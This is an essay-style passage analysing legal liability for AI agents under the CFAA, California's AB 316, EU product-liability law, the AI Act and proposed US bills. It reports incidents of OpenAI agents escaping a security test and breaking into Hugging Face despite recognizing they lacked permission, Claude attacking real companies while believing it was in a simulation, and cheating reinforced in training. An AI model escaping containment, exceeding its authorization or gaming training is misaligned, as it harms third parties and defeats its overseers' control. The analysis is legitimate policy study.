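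Hobbhahn's description implies that better security may not be enough. If agents can escape an environment that its designers thought secure, companies also have to change what the agents are inclined to do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which even the best current practices fail.

Woodward leaves out the agents' instructions to use only the specified flaw. Many agents recognized that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so it is misleading to say that they simply did what OpenAI had asked. His description fits Anthropic's tests better, because Claude had instructions to attack and false information about where it was.

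But OpenAI may have been able to control the agents, even though they have been called rogue. Its staff had seen unauthorized messages and internet use in May, and had found agents in control of an internal system two days before the security tests resumed. OpenAI also had some control over the agents' habits. It later found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. A company has less excuse for what its agents do when its own training reinforced that kind of behaviour.

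OpenAI therefore did not control which company its agents would attack, but it controlled whether to resume the test, how closely to watch it and, to some extent, what it rewarded in training. Himmelreich draws the same distinction for an officer who launches a drone without knowing whom it will hit. OpenAI's position is worse than that of an officer with no reason to expect trouble, because its own systems had already raised alarms.

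### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

American prosecutors would probably consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Robert Morris for his worm. On August 3 Schneier, a security expert, asked why the government was not charging OpenAI, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped from the lab. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, had already called the attack a "crime", as Booth reported. But the Act contains several offences, and each requires more than an unauthorized break-in. Cohen and colleagues point to those that apply to a person who:

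- intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information;
- accesses one with intent to defraud;
- knowingly sends code that intentionally causes damage;
- intentionally accesses one without authorization and recklessly causes damage.

A protected computer is, in practice, almost any computer connected to the internet. The incidents compare as follows:

| | Chinese hackers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
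|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's access count as a person's or company's? | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
| Did the victim authorize it? | No | No | No |
| Did a person intend access to the victim? | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The Act punishes people and companies, not software, so a prosecutor would have to show that the agents' access was also OpenAI's. A prosecutor could plausibly argue this, because the court treated the worm's access as Morris's own even though he was not at the computers it entered. OpenAI started the agents, gave them their task and supplied the computers they ran on.

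Authorization is the easiest element to settle. OpenAI could permit attacks on its own test machines but not on Hugging Face's. Claude's belief that it was in a simulation also didn't authorize it to attack real companies that had never given permission.

Intent is much harder to prove. According to the companies, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended the agents to enter the victims' computers or knew they were doing so. Morris, by contrast, designed his worm to enter other people's computers.

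If someone shoots at an enemy and kills a bystander, criminal law transfers the shooter's intent from the enemy to the bystander. That rule doesn't apply to OpenAI, even though it intended a break-in at a different target, because the original intent has to be criminal. Intending to shoot a paper target isn't criminal, and neither was OpenAI's intent, since it meant the agents to attack machines that it had every right to attack.

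Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they lacked permission, which might be treated as the missing intent. When employees commit crimes in the course of their work, their intent can be attributed to the company, making it criminally liable, but extending this rule to software would be a large step. The agents' reasoning also helps OpenAI in one respect, because it records that the company had not authorized the attack.

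A prosecutor could also argue wilful blindness, since OpenAI's staff had plenty of warnings, but would have to show that someone deliberately avoided confirming what the agents were likely to do. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. If so, different teams knew different parts of what was happening, which looks more like poor organization than wilful blindness. Emails showing that one manager knew all of it would make the case much stronger.

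Given the earlier warnings, a jury might well find OpenAI reckless for switching off safeguards while leaving the agents some connection to outside networks. But even the last offence on the list requires intentional access. Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court let a claim under the Act proceed after a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car. Unlike OpenAI's access to Hugging Face, however, the carmaker's access to the car was intentional.

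The answer might be different if a company repeated the test now with the same agents and the same weak containment, knowing that the agents would almost certainly break into somebody's systems. A prosecutor could then argue that the company intended the access even without knowing who the victim would be, as a bomber intends to injure whoever is nearby.

In June 2026 an executive order told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. The order clearly covers people like the Chinese hackers, who used an agent to do this, but it does not change what prosecutors would have to prove against OpenAI or Anthropic. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their reasons whenever they reduce safeguards, because a careful risk assessment can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. But such records can also hurt a company. For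 example, a victim's lawyer could use OpenAI's report that it decided on June 27 not to stop a test.

Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation of it, so they face the same difficulty with intent. The Act excludes claims for negligent design of software. An ordinary negligence suit would fit the facts better, because a victim could argue that OpenAI carelessly resumed its tests after July 5, or that Anthropic and Irregular should have checked whether the simulation was connected to the internet.

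Hugging Face seems unlikely to sue, because its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for cooperating. The security firm that ran Claude's booby-trapped software might be more willing. If it lost only the money it spent on investigation and repairs, a court might reject its claim because the loss was purely economic. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty and malfunction rule would remove much of that difficulty, since a person who did what Claude did would probably have committed a crime.

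## Statutes and bills on harm done by AI agents

Legislators have started to write rules for harm that AI agents cause without orders. Those who have addressed the point directly do not let a company escape liability just because its agent acted on its own. They disagree about whom the victim may sue, for which injuries, and whether the victim must prove that someone was careless.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

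Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). In Case B, neither the developer nor the user could use the defense that the agent sent the false letter on its own.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this argument. Air Canada had tried it after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" that was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about $812.

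TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about what an AI system did. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that it does not, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. Defendants may still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that another "person or entity" was partly at fault. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the amended bill by 78 votes to 0.

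These exceptions let the developer in Case B make its best argument, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. It may not argue that the agent acted alone, though it would use much the same evidence for both arguments. The debtor still has to prove every part of the claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 should defeat the argument that the agent's own act was a superseding cause. It should also keep a jury from assigning part of the fault to the agent, because that would in effect revive Air Canada's argument.

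AB 316 in effect treats an AI agent as an instrument of the people who built and used it. The agent's autonomy does not reduce the total they owe for harm it causes, but the law leaves courts to decide how to divide that total among them.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union treats an AI agent as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's computers, but excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

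Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product's safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, the directive rejects Matthias's view that it is unjust to hold manufacturers responsible for what learning machines do, though a manufacturer can owe money without deserving blame.

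Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers therefore remains responsible for defects that arise long after release, when a gun maker would no longer have control of a pistol it had sold.

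Under another defence, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect, either at release or while the product remained under its control. Member states may abolish this defence in some circumstances. Where it exists, it is harder to use than arguing in a negligence suit that the harm was unforeseeable, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this manufacturer knew. If 1,000 realistic test jobs would almost certainly reveal that an agent makes false accusations, the developer could not rely on the defence merely because it never ran them.

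The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the product caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. The presumptions resemble Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, except that they concern defects in the product rather than the developer's carelessness.

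A manufacturer is no less liable to the victim when someone else contributes to the harm, for instance by exploiting a security flaw. The American statute on guns does almost the reverse, since it can treat a crime as the sole cause of an injury even if the gun was defective.

However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. In Case B, the debtor could claim for the damage if the agent burst the pipes in the debtor's home, but not for lost wages or a ruined reputation if the agent sent the false letter. Hugging Face could not claim, because the directive compensates only human beings.

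The directive also does not cover the user who set the agent to work. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against users. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, required them to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, and it did so that October. A European debtor suing over the letter must therefore rely on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

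### Investigations under the AI Act

The European Commission can also act against a developer even when no victim sues. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

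By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organizations' systems, how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The article also mentions lawyers who argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

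The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The Commission could argue that the tests fall outside the exemption because the agents ended up on real companies' computers. The companies could answer that they had planned simulations, and that the agents' escape did not turn these into real-world testing.

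Based on the wording alone, the companies have a fairly good argument about models they had not released, but a much weaker one about models already on sale. OpenAI's attack involved both kinds. A broad exemption would also, oddly, restrict developers least on their newest and least understood models.

The AI Act regulates the agent's underlying model much as a safety law regulates a product. The provider cannot avoid a fine by showing that no employee chose the target. But victims do not receive the fine, so the Act does not settle who compensates them.

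### The bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy

In the United States, the attacks drew attention to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose offences require a human state of mind that prosecutors would struggle to prove. On October 1, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to amend it. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, summarizes whom the bill would make liable:

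- operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking;
- developers who fail to put reasonable safeguards in place, if they knew or had reason to know what their system could do.

According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), both groups would face criminal as well as civil liability, and the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

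The rule for operators is ambiguous as these reports describe it. Recklessness is normally a person's state of mind, but here it seems to describe the agent's behaviour. If operators only have to know that they are running an agent, someone who asked for a debtor's new address could become a criminal because the agent guessed its way into a phone company's records. If they also have to know that the agent will behave recklessly, the offence would cover few people except those who had already seen it break in somewhere. Robert Morris's appeal depended on a similar question about the word "intentionally".

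For developers, the test looks like negligence, which is stricter than the recklessness test Hawley had described a few days earlier. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Prison is an unusual penalty for carelessness, which ordinarily leads to damages, and it is especially unusual under a statute whose offences mostly require intent or knowledge. OpenAI would have had difficulty defending itself under either test in July 2026. It was measuring how well its models could hack, so it knew they could, and its staff had already seen agents get around their restrictions.

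The bill treats the agent partly as a product that needs safeguards and partly as a dangerous animal that its keeper should control. Unlike AB 316, it would let the agent's autonomy affect who pays, because people who never intended a break-in could be liable under the hacking statute. It would not help the debtor in Case B, since sending a false letter is not hacking.

The bill remains a proposal, and reports differ on whether the senators had introduced it by the start of October. LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

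### The September hearing

Hawley had already called AI agents "a product" on September 30, 2026, at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee he chairs. He said that whoever makes one recklessly should be responsible if it shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this as a summary of the case for new law. The comparison works because a company can be held responsible for its employees' intent but, so far, not for its software's.

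Ohm praised the flexibility of the existing common law and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could also act. But he wanted Congress to let victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute. He also wanted strict liability when a cyberattack by an agent kills or seriously injures someone.

The main objection came from two senators in Hawley's own party, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, who stressed that the United States must not fall behind China. The day before, President Trump had met AI executives who signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". The worry about China is more persuasive against rules that delay every new model than against a bill that applies when an agent damages somebody's computers. Even so, American developers would bear costs that a Chinese company beyond the reach of American courts could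 avoid.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, raised a different problem with Johnson. Hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies, so he was unsure that an amendment for AI agents would help. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thought that prosecutors might not need one. He argued that after several attacks, a company could no longer deny that the next one was "at a minimum knowing". That goes too far as a general rule, because knowing that some agents break out is different from knowing that a particular agent will. The argument is much more convincing for a company that repeats a test after its agents have already escaped from it.

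The White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The same article reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under existing law. If Weil is even partly right, the administration's preference for lawsuits is a reason for it to support clearer liability rules.

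Trump's executive order of June 2026 told prosecutors to focus on people who use AI to break into computers. It treats the agent as a tool that somebody deliberately uses, like a burglar's crowbar, so it does not address cases where an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to.

### Other models for federal law

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Hawley introduced the bill with Dick Durbin, a Democrat, in September 2025, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In a statement published by the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley compared AI systems to a defective toy car that injures a child.

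National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that, under the proposed law, deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and able to pay. The option to seek dismissal would protect many small businesses, but it would also give them less reason to supervise an agent, at least if courts seldom treated poor supervision as misuse.

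Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, which matters in Case B because the debtor never bought or used the agent. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, another draft Senate bill would make developers pay for harms including financial harm and reputational injury, both of which the debtor suffered because of the false letter. But that bill would also override state rules on AI, so Californians might gain a claim but lose AB 316, depending on its final wording.

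The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model bill based on the law of explosives. It would treat the most powerful systems as an ultrahazardous activity, with strict liability only if they caused a catastrophe. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. This difficulty is real but does not by itself require strict liability, since the European directive handles it by ordering disclosure and presuming a defect if a company refuses.

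Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), would require agents to act in the user's best interest and the Federal Trade Commission to keep a register of trusted ones (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill treats agents as neither products nor weapons. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) compares such agents to fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests first.

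This would have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent committed him to an expensive sponsorship in Davos. It does less to protect outsiders. The agent in Case B was being loyal to its user when it lied about the debtor to get the user's money back.

### Less liability in return for safety

Some legislators have proposed limiting developers' liability. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system was not liable for harm the system caused, though the victim could have rebutted that presumption.

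The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect the developers of AI systems that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents explaining how its model works, what its limits are and how it is meant to behave. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

Both bills would require developers to earn protection, through a certificate or published test results. Congress set no such condition when it gave gun makers immunity in 2005. The requirement could make agents safer if certifiers set demanding tests and kept them up to date, but certifiers who compete for developers' business might set easy ones.

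Under the gun statute, there is usually a criminal whom the victim can sue, even if that person has no money. The RISE Act similarly leaves a professional responsible for work done with AI, which it treats as a tool. This makes sense if a doctor reads the system's advice before acting on it, but much less sense if an agent handles patients' requests overnight and the doctor sees the results in the morning.

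SB 813 had no such limit. In Case A, a certified developer could blame the user who ordered the harassment, much as a gun maker blames the shooter. In Case B, the presumption would protect the developer even though nobody ordered the false letter. A debtor who could not rebut the presumption might be able to sue only the user, who had been careful.
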